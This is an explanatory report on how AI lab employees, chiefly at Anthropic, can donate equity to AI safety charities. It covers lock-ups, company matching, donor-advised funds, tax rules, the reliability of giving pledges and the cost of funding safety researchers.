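The delay matters more for larger gifts. If she donates a fifth of the 27,000 shares that will have vested by May 2027, or 5,400 shares, she could sell 2,100 on the first day of trading and the other 3,300 after the annual results. She would finish the gift early in 2027 and have 4,050 saleable shares left for taxes and her own use. At $126 a share, the gift would be worth about $680,000 before tax. If she wants to donate half, or 13,500 shares, she will still be 4,050 short after her first two chances to sell, even if she keeps nothing for herself. She would have to wait until May to give the remaining shares, or probably until July to sell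 them.

Most of the wait came before the IPO. During her first 22 months at the company, she could raise cash from her equity only through a tender offer for which she probably didn't qualify. If a project had needed $50,000 in the summer of 2026, she could have funded it only from her salary or savings, or through a charitable fund that could turn her August gift into cash.

### xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

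Staff at xAI with shares in its owner, SpaceX, have faced a similar staggered lock-up since the company listed in June 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that most pre-listing shareholders could sell in stages, after earnings reports and on fixed dates. Elon Musk could not sell any of his shares for 366 days. Since the listing, the share price has swung so widely that an employee selling near the low would have raised only about half as much for charity as one selling near the peak.

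OpenAI is still private, and its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. The company is expected to list in 2027. If it went public in the middle of that year with the customary 180-day lock-up, most staff could not sell freely until about the start of 2028, more than seven months after the largest release at Anthropic.

Google DeepMind researchers receive Alphabet shares, which trade publicly, so they can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer or for a lock-up to end. A researcher who joined DeepMind in January 2025 with a one-year cliff could have sold shares to fund safety work throughout 2026, while someone hired by Anthropic in the same month was still waiting for her first chance to sell.

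## How shares reach a charity: employer matching, donor-advised funds and tax

An employee who can transfer her shares can either sell them and donate the after-tax proceeds or donate the shares themselves. At most companies, donating the shares is better because it avoids tax on their growth. At Anthropic, the difference is much larger because the company adds shares of its own to the gift.

### Anthropic's match

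Anthropic let early staff pledge up to 50% of an equity grant and offered to give three shares for every one they gave. For later hires, it cut the match to one share for one, on up to 25% of the grant. People who already had the early terms kept them. The lower ratio applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024, according to the plan's terms as quoted by Protos.

Employees can pledge shares that haven't vested yet, but they can donate only vested ones, and the company makes its contribution after they donate. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for the August 2026 gifts, or about $71 for each of the 28 million Class N shares it contributed. At the 4 December price of $126, the same shares would be worth $3.5 billion. Anthropic matches in shares, not dollars, so the charity gains or loses as the price changes until it sells.

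According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Class N shares become ordinary voting shares (Class A) when the holder sells them, so a charity should be able to get the normal market price. Employees who pledge shares also receive Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to what each person has pledged.

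Suppose two employees each have a grant of 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the IPO price of $83. The first has the early terms and pledges the maximum of 50,000 shares. Anthropic adds 150,000, so charities receive 200,000 shares worth $16.6 million, twice the value of her whole grant. The second joined later and pledges her maximum of 25,000 shares. Anthropic adds another 25,000, so charities receive $4.15 million. The first total is four times the second because the higher match ratio and the higher cap each double the amount. If the first employee had pledged only 25,000 shares, charities would have received $8.3 million.

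Up to the cap, the first employee gives 25 cents of her own shares for each dollar that reaches charity, and the second gives 50 cents. Above the cap, both give the full dollar.

The employee with 48,000 shares who joined in January 2025 would get the 1:1 match. If she gives 5,400 shares at $126, charities receive about $1.36 million, including the match. The plan matches donated shares, so she would probably get no match if she sold them and gave the cash. She would also pay tax on the sale, leaving about $440,000 for charity at the top rates in California. Selling early in 2027 might get money to a charity a few months sooner than waiting until she can give the shares, but the charity would receive less than a third as much.

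### What the pledges are worth in total

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026, according to its prospectus. UA.News reports that TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at about $23 billion and expected the company to add about $53 billion.

These figures are consistent if about 84% of the reserved shares are for 3:1 pledges. That would be 462 million shares, matching 154 million from staff. The remaining 88 million would match the same number at 1:1. Staff would then have pledged 242 million shares in all, worth $23 billion at TechCrunch's price of about $95. With a different split, the staff total could be anywhere from 183 million shares, if every pledge were at 3:1, to 550 million, if every pledge were at 1:1.

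The next table shows the value of the pledges and the match at four share prices. It uses exactly 550 million matching shares, so the match at $95 is slightly below TechCrunch's figure.

| Share price | Staff pledges | Company match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, 25 November) | $17.9 billion | $40.6 billion | $58.5 billion |
| $83 (IPO) | $20.1 billion | $45.7 billion | $65.7 billion |
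| $95 (TechCrunch's estimate) | $23.0 billion | $52.3 billion | $75.2 billion |
| $126 (4 December) | $30.5 billion | $69.3 billion | $99.8 billion |

The total rose by more than $40 billion in nine days without anyone pledging another share. Analysts' price targets in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* range from $90 to $181.90, which would put the total between $71 billion and $144 billion.

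Most employees seem to pledge much less than the match allows. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. The 242 million pledged shares are less than 9% of the 2.8 billion in staff options and RSUs. This comparison is rough because some people also own shares outright and the reserve wouldn't include pledges above the cap. But the reserve would be several times larger if early staff had all pledged half of their grants.

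### Who pays for the match

Anthropic pays for the match by issuing shares instead of spending cash, which dilutes the other shareholders. Protos reports that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares at the end of September. Issuing another 550 million would reduce a 1% stake to about 0.97%.

Some of the shareholders who bear this cost had already promised their shares to good causes. The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares at the IPO price. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company set up to spread the benefits of AI, has nearly 850 million, and other staff have pledged about 242 million. Together these shares make up around 14% of the company, so perhaps $14 of every $100 of match comes from money already meant for good causes. Most of the rest comes from Amazon, Google and other investors, who would probably have spent very little of it on AI safety.

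It is harder to tell what Anthropic would have done without the match. It might have put the same shares into the Public Benefit Fund, in which case the match mainly changes who decides where the money goes. That could still matter a lot to a safety donor, because the fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

Without the match, Anthropic might also have had to offer higher pay to attract the same people. Some of them would have donated part of the extra pay, so the match may have replaced some gifts they would have made anyway. This effect is probably small for staff who joined in 2021 or 2022, when a 3:1 match on shares worth 26 cents did not look like much money.

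### Donor-advised funds

Few safety nonprofits are equipped to receive shares in a private company, hold them for a year and sell them. A donor-advised fund does this for them. The organisation that runs the fund, called the sponsor, is a charity. KSL names Daffy as one of the sponsors Anthropic works with.

The employee transfers shares to an account at the sponsor and can't take them back. For tax purposes, she has now given to charity. The sponsor sells the shares when it can and invests the proceeds, which grow tax-free. She then recommends a grant, say $200,000 to a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The sponsor checks that the group qualifies and sends the money. The sponsor legally makes the final decision, but it rarely rejects a recommended grant to an ordinary charity.

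No law sets a deadline for donors to recommend grants from a donor-advised fund. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no such minimum, as Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF* notes. An employee can give shares in 2026, receive the match, take her deduction and still have funded no safety work by 2036. Adam Nash, chief executive of the donor-advised fund Daffy, told the Associated Press that people who work in AI "are giving now". He has an interest in saying so, and money counts as given once it enters his fund, even if it hasn't yet reached a working charity.

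The delay can make sense if a donor expects much better projects in two years, because the fund lets her take the match now and choose later. The fund also helps someone who has three weeks to decide on a donation and has never assessed a nonprofit, because she can commit the shares before picking a charity. But she gets the tax benefit when the shares enter the fund, so after that she has no financial reason to choose a charity.

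If the sponsor sells the shares at once, the charity knows how much money there is. But a $1 million grant budget held in shares valued at $126 each would shrink to $586,000 if the price went back to its November low.

### Work that the match can't fund

The match covers only gifts to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, including donor-advised funds, universities and most safety research groups. These charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Groups that mainly lobby usually register under section 501(c)(4) instead, and the match doesn't cover gifts to them or to political campaigns.

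An employee who thinks legislation is the best way to make AI safer can therefore give much less to advocacy groups and political committees than to a charity from the same shares. Suppose she has $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. With the 3:1 match, she can deliver $4 million to a charity. If she gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) group, it gets $1 million and she gets no deduction. A gift of shares to a political committee counts as a sale for tax purposes, so after paying tax at California's top rates she would have about $629,000 left for the committee. The gift to the committee would have to do more than six times as much good per dollar as the gift to the charity to be the better choice, or more than three times as much with the 1:1 match.

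That may be realistic for a small part of her giving. Federal law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, so a billionaire can't give the same campaign more than an employee can. She could make these gifts from her salary and keep her shares for charities.

A donor-advised fund can't make grants to individuals, so an independent researcher needs a charity to receive the money on her behalf. Such charities usually charge a fee of several percent, and the arrangement takes time to set up.

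### The tax on selling and the tax on giving

In the United States, someone who sells shares pays tax on the gain, which is the sale price minus what the shares cost her for tax purposes (the "basis"). On shares she has held for more than a year, the top federal rate is 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. California's top rate adds another 13.3%. At these rates the total is 37.1%, so selling $1 million of shares with a basis of zero leaves her about $629,000.

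If she gives the shares to a charity, nobody pays tax on the gain, because the charity is exempt. It can sell the shares for the full $1 million, and she can deduct that amount from her taxable income. If she sells first and gives the $629,000 left after tax, the charity gets less and her deduction is smaller.

The match is the company's own gift, so the employee can't deduct it. Companies generally don't treat matching gifts as part of an employee's pay, but Longterm Wiki lists this as an open question for Anthropic's programme. If the match did count as pay, an employee who gave $1 million at a 3:1 match could owe tax on $3 million that she never received.

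### Why RSUs are different

The zero-basis example applies to founders and to early staff who bought their shares cheaply years ago. Shares paid as RSUs count as wages on the day the employee receives them. At the top rates, federal income tax, Medicare tax and California tax come to more than half of the shares' value, so an employee who receives $1 million of shares keeps about $470,000 worth.

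Her basis is then the value on the day she received them. If she gives the remaining shares immediately, she avoids no capital gains tax because there is no gain yet, but she still gets a deduction and, at Anthropic, the match. If the price doubles first and she has held the shares for more than a year, giving them avoids tax only on the gain, which is half their value. The tax case for giving shares is therefore weaker for most people who joined in 2025 or 2026 than for colleagues who joined earlier.

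Options can be worse, because the gain on exercising ordinary options counts as wages even if the employee doesn't sell anything. Suppose an early employee exercised 50,000 options at 52 cents when the shares were worth $71, in order to donate the shares. She would have about $3.5 million of taxable pay and a tax bill of roughly $1.9 million before any deduction. She would recover some of that through the deduction, partly in later years, but she would still need a lot of cash to pay the tax. Before the IPO, that could have stopped someone with a large paper fortune from making a matched gift.

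American companies can also grant "incentive" stock options. Employees usually owe no ordinary income tax when they exercise these options, though they may owe tax under a parallel system called the alternative minimum tax. An employee who sells or gives away the shares within a year of exercising, or within two years of the grant, loses this treatment.

### How much a donor can deduct

A person can deduct the full market value of shares she has held for more than a year if she gives them to a public charity, including a donor-advised fund. The deduction in any year is limited to 30% of her income, or 60% for cash, and she can carry the excess forward for up to five years. For shares held for a year or less, she can normally deduct no more than her basis.

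A donor with a steady income of $500,000 who gives $1 million of long-held shares can deduct at most $150,000 a year. That comes to $900,000 over six years, and the remaining $100,000 is never deductible. The limit doesn't affect the charity, which has the full $1 million from the start.

The limit is much higher in a year when she also sells shares. If she earns $400,000 and makes a $2 million gain, her limit is $720,000. Most Anthropic staff can't sell much until 2027, so many of them will be able to use the largest deductions that year. Someone who gave shares in August 2026 can carry her unused deduction into 2027.

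The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 made two changes that took effect in 2026. First, a donor can now deduct only the part of her giving that exceeds 0.5% of her income. If she earns $10 million, she saves no tax on the first $50,000 she gives. Second, each dollar deducted by someone in the top bracket now saves at most 35 cents of tax, down from 37. A $1 million deduction can therefore save up to $350,000 of federal tax if it offsets salary, but less if it offsets long-term gains, which would have been taxed at only 20%.

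Both changes are small compared with the match. For each dollar she gives, an employee who pledged at 3:1 loses about two cents of tax relief, while the company adds three dollars. Both changes slightly favour one large gift in a high-income year over several small ones, and a donor-advised fund makes it easy to give that way.

### Private shares, and sales already agreed

To deduct a gift of private shares worth more than $10,000, the donor needs an independent appraisal done no more than 60 days before the gift. The company board's valuation can't replace this appraisal. Protos notes that Anthropic's board set its figure of about $71 a share for the company's accounts and discounted it because the shares didn't yet trade publicly. Donors in the August round needed a valuation that would satisfy the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

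Shares that trade freely on Nasdaq need no appraisal, since their price is public. But if shares are still under a lock-up that materially lowers their value, the IRS doesn't treat them as publicly traded for appraisal purposes. The donor may then need an appraisal, and the appraiser may value the shares below the market price.

Donors can also give too late. If a sale is practically certain when someone donates the shares, the IRS can treat her as having sold them and tax her on the gain. In *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), Scott Hoensheid had given shares in a family company to a donor-advised fund two days before the company's sale closed. The US Tax Court made him pay tax on the gain. It also refused his deduction of about $3.3 million because his appraisal didn't meet the rules.

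Employees run this risk mainly around tender offers. Someone who agrees to sell her shares and then gives them to a fund the day before the offer completes is in much the same position as Hoensheid. She should make the gift before she commits to the sale and leave the fund free to decide whether to take part. An ordinary gift of Nasdaq shares is much safer, because the charity can keep them or sell them to anyone.

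### Staff in the UK

Google DeepMind is based in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI have staff there. In the UK, someone who gives listed shares to a charity pays no capital gains tax and can deduct the shares' full value from taxable income. At the top rate of 45%, giving £100,000 of Alphabet shares saves up to £45,000 of income tax. The UK has no equivalent of the American 30% limit, but donors can't carry unused relief into later years.

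In the UK, gifts of private shares avoid capital gains tax but usually bring no income tax relief. Anthropic's London staff therefore became eligible for that relief on the day the company listed, while DeepMind's staff already were because Alphabet's shares are publicly traded. The relief applies only to gifts to UK charities, and the employer match requires 501(c)(3) status, which most UK charities lack. A donor who wants both the relief and the match may need one of the few donor-advised funds that qualify in both countries.

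### OpenAI's delayed donation round

OpenAI let staff donate equity in 2021 and 2022, then stopped for about three years. Field (2025) reports in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that in 2024, after the $1.5 billion sale to SoftBank, the company told employees to expect a chance to donate soon. It then put the plan on hold indefinitely. In November 2025 it emailed current and former staff to say that those with eligible shares could now donate. A person familiar with the matter told Field that this was about 18 months late, and that OpenAI had used the prospect of donating equity to recruit people.

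People had less time to decide in the new round than the 20 business days a tender offer would have allowed. OpenAI strongly recommended consulting a tax or financial adviser, which was hard to do before the deadline. Some people also had fewer units left to give because of the long hold and short notice.

During the hold, employees who wanted to donate their equity had to sell it in a tender offer and give the cash. In October 2025 they could get about $430 a unit. If the whole amount was a long-term gain, tax at California's top rates would have left $270 for charity. In the November donation round, a unit was worth about $483, and a donor could give the full value. An employee who sold in October to donate the cash would therefore have given 44% less per unit than one who waited until November. Field's source thought part of the price rise came from the company's restructuring, which reduced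 what OpenAI might one day owe its nonprofit.

Field mentions no match at OpenAI, so a donor there would need to give equity worth twice as much as a new Anthropic employee's gift, and four times as much as an early employee's, for a charity to receive the same amount. Google has long matched staff donations, but only up to about $10,000 a year.

### Manifund's swap

Manifund (2025), a charity that runs a website for funding projects, proposed a swap between two donors that would let Anthropic's staff fund charities before they could sell their shares.

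In its example, Alice works at Anthropic and wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. She puts $25,000 of stock into an account at Manifund, and the 3:1 match brings the total to $100,000. Dave, who has been earning to give, puts in $100,000 of cash, and they swap. Alice can send the cash to MATS immediately, while Dave holds the stock until it can be sold and then chooses a charity for the proceeds.

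Alice might want the swap even if she expects the stock to keep rising, because the company could fail and a training programme that starts in 2025 can produce researchers sooner than one that starts in 2028. If Anthropic does very well, other donors will also have far more money by 2028, so an early dollar should be worth more. Manifund adds that Alice's values could change by then. Dave gets a stake in a company he can't otherwise easily invest in, and more money to give if it succeeds.

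The swap doesn't create any new charitable money on the day. Dave's $100,000 goes to MATS instead of wherever he would have sent it. If he would have funded another good project that week, the swap mostly changes which donor funds which project. But if he would have left the cash in a fund for years, the swap pays for $100,000 of safety work sooner.

The swap would also have cost Alice much more than Manifund's example suggested. In the example, the stock rises fivefold by 2028 and Dave gets $500,000. The stock actually rose 14.8-fold between the March 2025 funding round and the IPO, so $100,000 of stock at that round's price became about $1.48 million. Alice would have been right to swap only if $100,000 for MATS in 2025 did more good than $1.48 million for some charity at the end of 2026.

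By late April 2025, Manifund had noted that Anthropic wasn't very interested in the swap and was working on a different arrangement with donor-advised funds. The swap remained a proposal because any transfer of Anthropic stock needed the company's approval. A donor in Dave's position can now buy the shares on Nasdaq.

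## Giving pledges by founders and employees, and how often such pledges are kept

Most of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to charity still belongs to them. Employees gave a small part of it in August 2026, and the founders can't transfer most of theirs until late 2027. How much reaches safety groups therefore depends on whether a few thousand people keep their pledges, in some cases years after making them.

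### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They seem to have first mentioned the pledge in passing in a video in December 2024, and Dario Amodei announced it in an essay in January 2026. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that his reasons were mostly about inequality. Amodei feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought rich people had an obligation to help prevent it. The pledge does not require the founders to fund any AI safety work.

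The pledge is a percentage of the founders' wealth, so its dollar value has grown a lot since then. In January, Forbes put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, so 80% of the seven founders' total was about $21 billion. By October the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and at the IPO price it was worth $112 billion. The $112 billion figure agrees with the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which show the seven holding a total of about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September. At the 4 December price of $126, the pledge would be worth about $169 billion.

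After giving away 80%, each founder would still have about $4 billion at the IPO price, slightly more than Forbes estimated each was worth when Amodei announced the pledge.

Anthropic describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its filing, and Canelakes (2026) raised the point again in *'Voluntary, revocable'* four days after the listing. A founder could halve or drop the pledge and face only embarrassment. The company also seems to be matching little or none of it, because matching half of the founders' shares at 3:1 would take about 2.5 billion shares, and Anthropic has reserved only about 550 million for everyone.

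The founders already have some cash to give. According to an NPR story carried by the radio station KBBI, they sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO. At $83 each, that comes to just under $2 billion before tax. One of the first gifts to become public is to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children that is unrelated to AI safety. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said at least one co-founder would soon donate to the programme.

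### What employees have promised

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That is roughly 2,650 people. If they pledged all of the estimated 242 million shares, the average pledge is about 91,000 shares, worth $7.6 million at the IPO price.

The typical pledge must be much smaller, because early staff hold so much of the equity. The participation rate is a poor guide to how much money is coming, because it counts someone who pledged 1% of a 2026 grant the same as someone who pledged half of a 2021 grant.

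Some people may have pledged for reasons other than charity. Pledging brings Class E votes. Thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board. An employee who cares about how the company is run therefore has a reason to pledge even if she hasn't thought about where she would donate.

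### The Public Benefit Fund

News reports often count these pledges together with Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. Employees do not choose what the fund pays for. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* describes it as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, the fund has no minimum payout and doesn't have to publish tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its equity for lobbying or political giving.

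UA.News reports that the fund may receive another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than 50% from the IPO price, and that the first threshold is about $124.50 a share. The shares closed above that on 4 December, though the terms may require the price to stay there for some time. Two per cent of the company is about 340 million shares, more than employees are thought to have pledged in total.

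Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The founders' pledge is about 8% of the company, the fund is 5%, the reserved match is a little over 3% and the staff pledges are about 1.4%. These add up to nearly 18%. Employees choose the charities only for their own pledges and the match, which together make up less than 5% of the company.

### Promises at other labs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024 with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the pledge in 2010 for billionaires willing to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. It is a moral commitment and is not legally binding. Altman received no stake in OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, so at that point his pledge mainly covered his other investments.

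Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also signed the pledge. Fore mentions reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon it. Musk's foundation has about $16 billion, but Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. As with Anthropic's fund, employees don't direct this money. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta who want to commit to giving mostly have to do so on their own.

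### How hard each promise is to undo

The table lists commitments from weakest to strongest. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10% of their income, usually until they retire. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly start-up founders, sign a contract to donate part of what they personally make from selling their company.

| Commitment | What holds the donor to it | What can still go wrong |
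|---|---|---|
| Public statement, including the Giving Pledge | Reputation | The donor changes their mind or keeps putting it off |
| Giving What We Can pledge | Reputation, a public list of members and a record of gifts | The donor resigns or stops reporting |
| Signed company pledge with a match | Losing the match | The donor keeps the shares anyway |
| Founders Pledge contract | The law | The shares become worthless, or someone has to sue |
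| Shares in a donor-advised fund | The donor no longer owns them | The money sits in the fund |
| Grant paid to a charity | The charity has the money | The charity spends it badly |

The Anthropic founders' pledge belongs in the first row, and employee pledges probably belong in the third. Only shares that employees have actually donated have moved to donor-advised funds, and many pledged shares haven't vested, so some outsiders were wrong to assume that employee pledges were all binding already. TechCrunch's estimate, as UA.News reports it, depends on employees fulfilling their commitments.

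The match increases what charities lose when an employee breaks a pledge, but not what the employee gains. If an employee has pledged $1 million of shares with almost no cost basis on 3:1 terms and sells them for herself instead, she keeps about $629,000 after tax at California's top rates, and charities lose $4 million, including the match. A person who cares at all about the charities will find that hard to justify. If a founder without a match does the same, he keeps the same $629,000, but charities lose only $1 million.

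So far, employees have moved only a small part of their pledges into stronger forms of commitment. The August 2026 round produced about 28 million matching shares, about 5% of the number Anthropic has reserved. Employees gave between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on the mix of match ratios. This is weak evidence about whether they will keep their pledges, because the round was a single opportunity to give and covered only vested shares.

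### What happened to earlier pledges

The best-known check on the Giving Pledge is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy. The institute compared estimates of signatories' wealth with the gifts it could find. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 166% after inflation. Only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of 22 American signatories who had died, the institute found that eight had met it.

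The figure for living signatories makes the pledge look worse than it is, because they can still give in their wills, and someone who donates billions while her shares triple will appear to be falling behind. The figure for signatories who have died is harder to excuse. The institute also estimated that about 80% of the original signatories' donations had gone to private foundations, where the money may stay for decades.

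Like Anthropic's founders, these people saw their fortunes grow faster than they gave them away. They are much less like a typical Anthropic employee. The Giving Pledge also sets no deadline before death, so a donor can keep the promise through a will that takes effect in 2060, too late to help a researcher who wants to make AI safer before 2030.

Giving What We Can's members are closer to lab staff in age and often in outlook. Its figures from the mid-2010s implied that about 6% of members a year either resigned or stopped reporting donations. Most of these members stopped reporting without resigning, and some may have kept giving. At 6% a year, 83% of members would remain after three years and 73% after five. The organisation's later evaluation of 2020 to 2022 found that total recorded giving held up better than the number of people reporting, because those who continued tended to give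 more.

An Anthropic employee can fulfil her pledge with a few transfers of shares, which makes it easier to keep than a Giving What We Can member's pledge to donate from her salary every year. But the employee's sums are much larger, and someone who gives away 10% of a salary without much trouble may hesitate to give away $5 million.

According to National Philanthropic Trust, which runs donor-advised funds, grants from such funds across the industry in 2023 equaled about 24% of the assets held at the end of 2022, far above the 5% that private foundations must pay out. But a few active accounts can produce a high overall rate while many others make no grants. A 2021 study for the Council of Michigan Foundations of more than 2,600 individual accounts at the state's community foundations found that 35% made no grants in 2020.

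Neither figure applies neatly to Anthropic's staff, because their accounts are new and hold large amounts of a single stock, some of which the sponsor may not yet be able to sell. Low payouts in 2026 would reveal little about the donors' intentions, but it would be a bad sign if an account were still full in 2029.

### Reasons to expect more, or less, from lab staff

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors may be different because they believe they are living through a dangerous and important period.

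A donor who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has a selfish reason to give soon as well as a moral one, since she may not expect to need savings for a long retirement. *donation timing under uncertainty about ai timelines*, an essay by a former technology start-up employee who has a large donor-advised fund, assumes that money won't matter after the "singularity", the point at which AI has changed everything. The author therefore wants to give an equal amount each year until then. A donor certain that she had five years left would give a fifth of her fund each year, but she would have to give faster if she thought it might be only two.

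The same belief can also lead to delay. People who think the next two years are decisive tend to work very long hours, and choosing where to give $5 million takes time. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". An employee may sincerely intend to give but keep postponing the decision until after the next model launch.

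Past giving is a reason for some confidence that Anthropic's founders will keep their pledges. Dario Amodei described his 2009 donations in a guest post for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They included $10,000, probably well over a tenth of his graduate-student income. Daniela Amodei has served on GiveWell's board. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early Anthropic investors who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, have gone further and moved their whole Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, AsiaOne reports.

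The founders also have less reason than most to keep their shares. Founders of public companies often delay giving because they would lose votes, but Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, as Financial Express explains. They could give away nearly all their ordinary stock and keep that majority.

Marcus Abramovitch, an effective altruist, is more sceptical. He thinks people rarely keep pledges like this one, and he notes that the founders have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism. He offered an even-odds bet that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Donations to any American charity would count, so presumably a transfer to a donor-advised fund would too. Abramovitch expects employees to be more reliable and suggests counting their gifts one by one instead of starting from what founders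 say.

The lock-up has since made this bet a poor test. Amodei raised only about $280 million in the IPO, and he can't transfer a large block of shares until about May 2027. To reach $1 billion, he would probably have to give away millions of shares within a few weeks. He could easily miss that target and still give away 80% by 2030. A better test would be how much the founders have transferred by the end of 2028, a year after the last restrictions should have ended.

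### Forecasts of total giving

Early forecasts of giving from Anthropic were far too low. In online discussions among effective altruists, one person suggested that staff might give $7.5 billion over 20 years. Another person thought $250 million to $1 billion was more realistic because almost nobody gives away half of what they have, and expected perhaps $100 million in the first few years.

An earlier estimate, made when Anthropic was about to raise money at a $60 billion valuation, assumed among other things that a fifth of employees would donate a fifth of their equity within four years, or 4% of staff equity. It came with an offer to bet at even odds that staff would give more than $400 million in that time, not counting the match. Someone replied that the assumption was very optimistic, but employees have since pledged almost 9% of staff equity.

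At the $71 a share that Anthropic used in its accounts, the August 2026 round alone was worth between $660 million and $2 billion before the match, which is above $400 million even at the low end. The matching shares added another $2 billion, taking the total well past the top of the $250 million to $1 billion range.

The main reason was the share price. At the $5.61 a share that investors paid in March 2025, the same donated shares would have been worth only about $50 million to $160 million. The sceptics may have been roughly right about how generous people would be but badly underestimated how rich they would become.

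Recent forecasts are much larger. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended donations, according to AsiaOne. TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion for Anthropic excludes the founders' pledge, and the Public Benefit Fund makes up just over half of that total.

A safety group needs a lower number for planning. Suppose employees abandon pledges at the 6% a year implied by Giving What We Can's old figures, take three years to transfer their shares, and then pay out 24% of what remains in their funds each year. About 35% of the pledged value would reach working charities within two years of the transfer. At the IPO price, that is $23 billion of the $65.7 billion in staff pledges and match, across all causes. These rates come from different groups of donors, so the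 true figure could easily be half or double that.

Even if the founders gave only a tenth of what they have promised, their donations would total about $11 billion at the IPO price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

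## What a donated dollar buys in AI safety

About $300,000 pays for a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit for a year, including computing power and overhead. This is an estimate, because few safety groups publish their cost per researcher. A beginner working alone might cost a third as much, and a senior researcher running large experiments more than twice as much.

### One researcher for a year

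Pay is usually the largest cost in AI safety work. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is offering fellows $160,000 for 2027. Its priority subjects include AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The company behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, advertises $250,000 to $350,000 for software engineers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders, lists both offers.

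The table builds on these figures and on the assumptions that payroll taxes and benefits add 20% to pay and that managers, offices and administration add another 30%. The compute figures and the beginner's costs are also assumptions.

| Yearly cost | Beginner working independently | Researcher at a nonprofit | Senior researcher with large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $80,000 | $160,000 | $350,000 |
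| Payroll taxes and benefits | Included in pay | $32,000 | $70,000 |
| Management, office, administration | $8,000 | $48,000 | $105,000 |
| Compute | $12,000 | $60,000 | $225,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

Compute costs vary the most from person to person. Someone who writes about AI policy needs almost no compute, while someone who trains models can need more than her salary's worth of it.

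Published grants are roughly in line with these totals. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences gave just over $10 million to 27 safety projects, an average of about $370,000, though one project can employ several people or last more than a year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has given 95 people an average of $59,000 each to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Some of those grants probably cover only part of a year.

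The $1.36 million matched gift from the Anthropic employee who joined in January 2025 would pay for about four and a half years of a nonprofit researcher's work at $300,000 a year.

### A fellowship place and a small organisation

MATS trains people in cohorts of around 100 and admits 4–7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. If a twelve-week place costs $52,000 ($15,000 for the stipend, $12,000 for compute and $25,000 for housing, office space, mentors and staff), each person who enters the field costs about $65,000. The cost of each additional researcher is higher, because a programme this selective picks people whom other employers also want, and some of them would have found safety jobs anyway.

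Shorter courses are cheaper. ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment, received a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If the money covered sixty places, each place cost about $17,000.

An organisation with four staff would need about $1.2 million a year at the middle rate in the table, but a donor doesn't have to pay for all of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, was looking for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, according to *Center on Long-Term Risk annual review and fundraiser 2025*.

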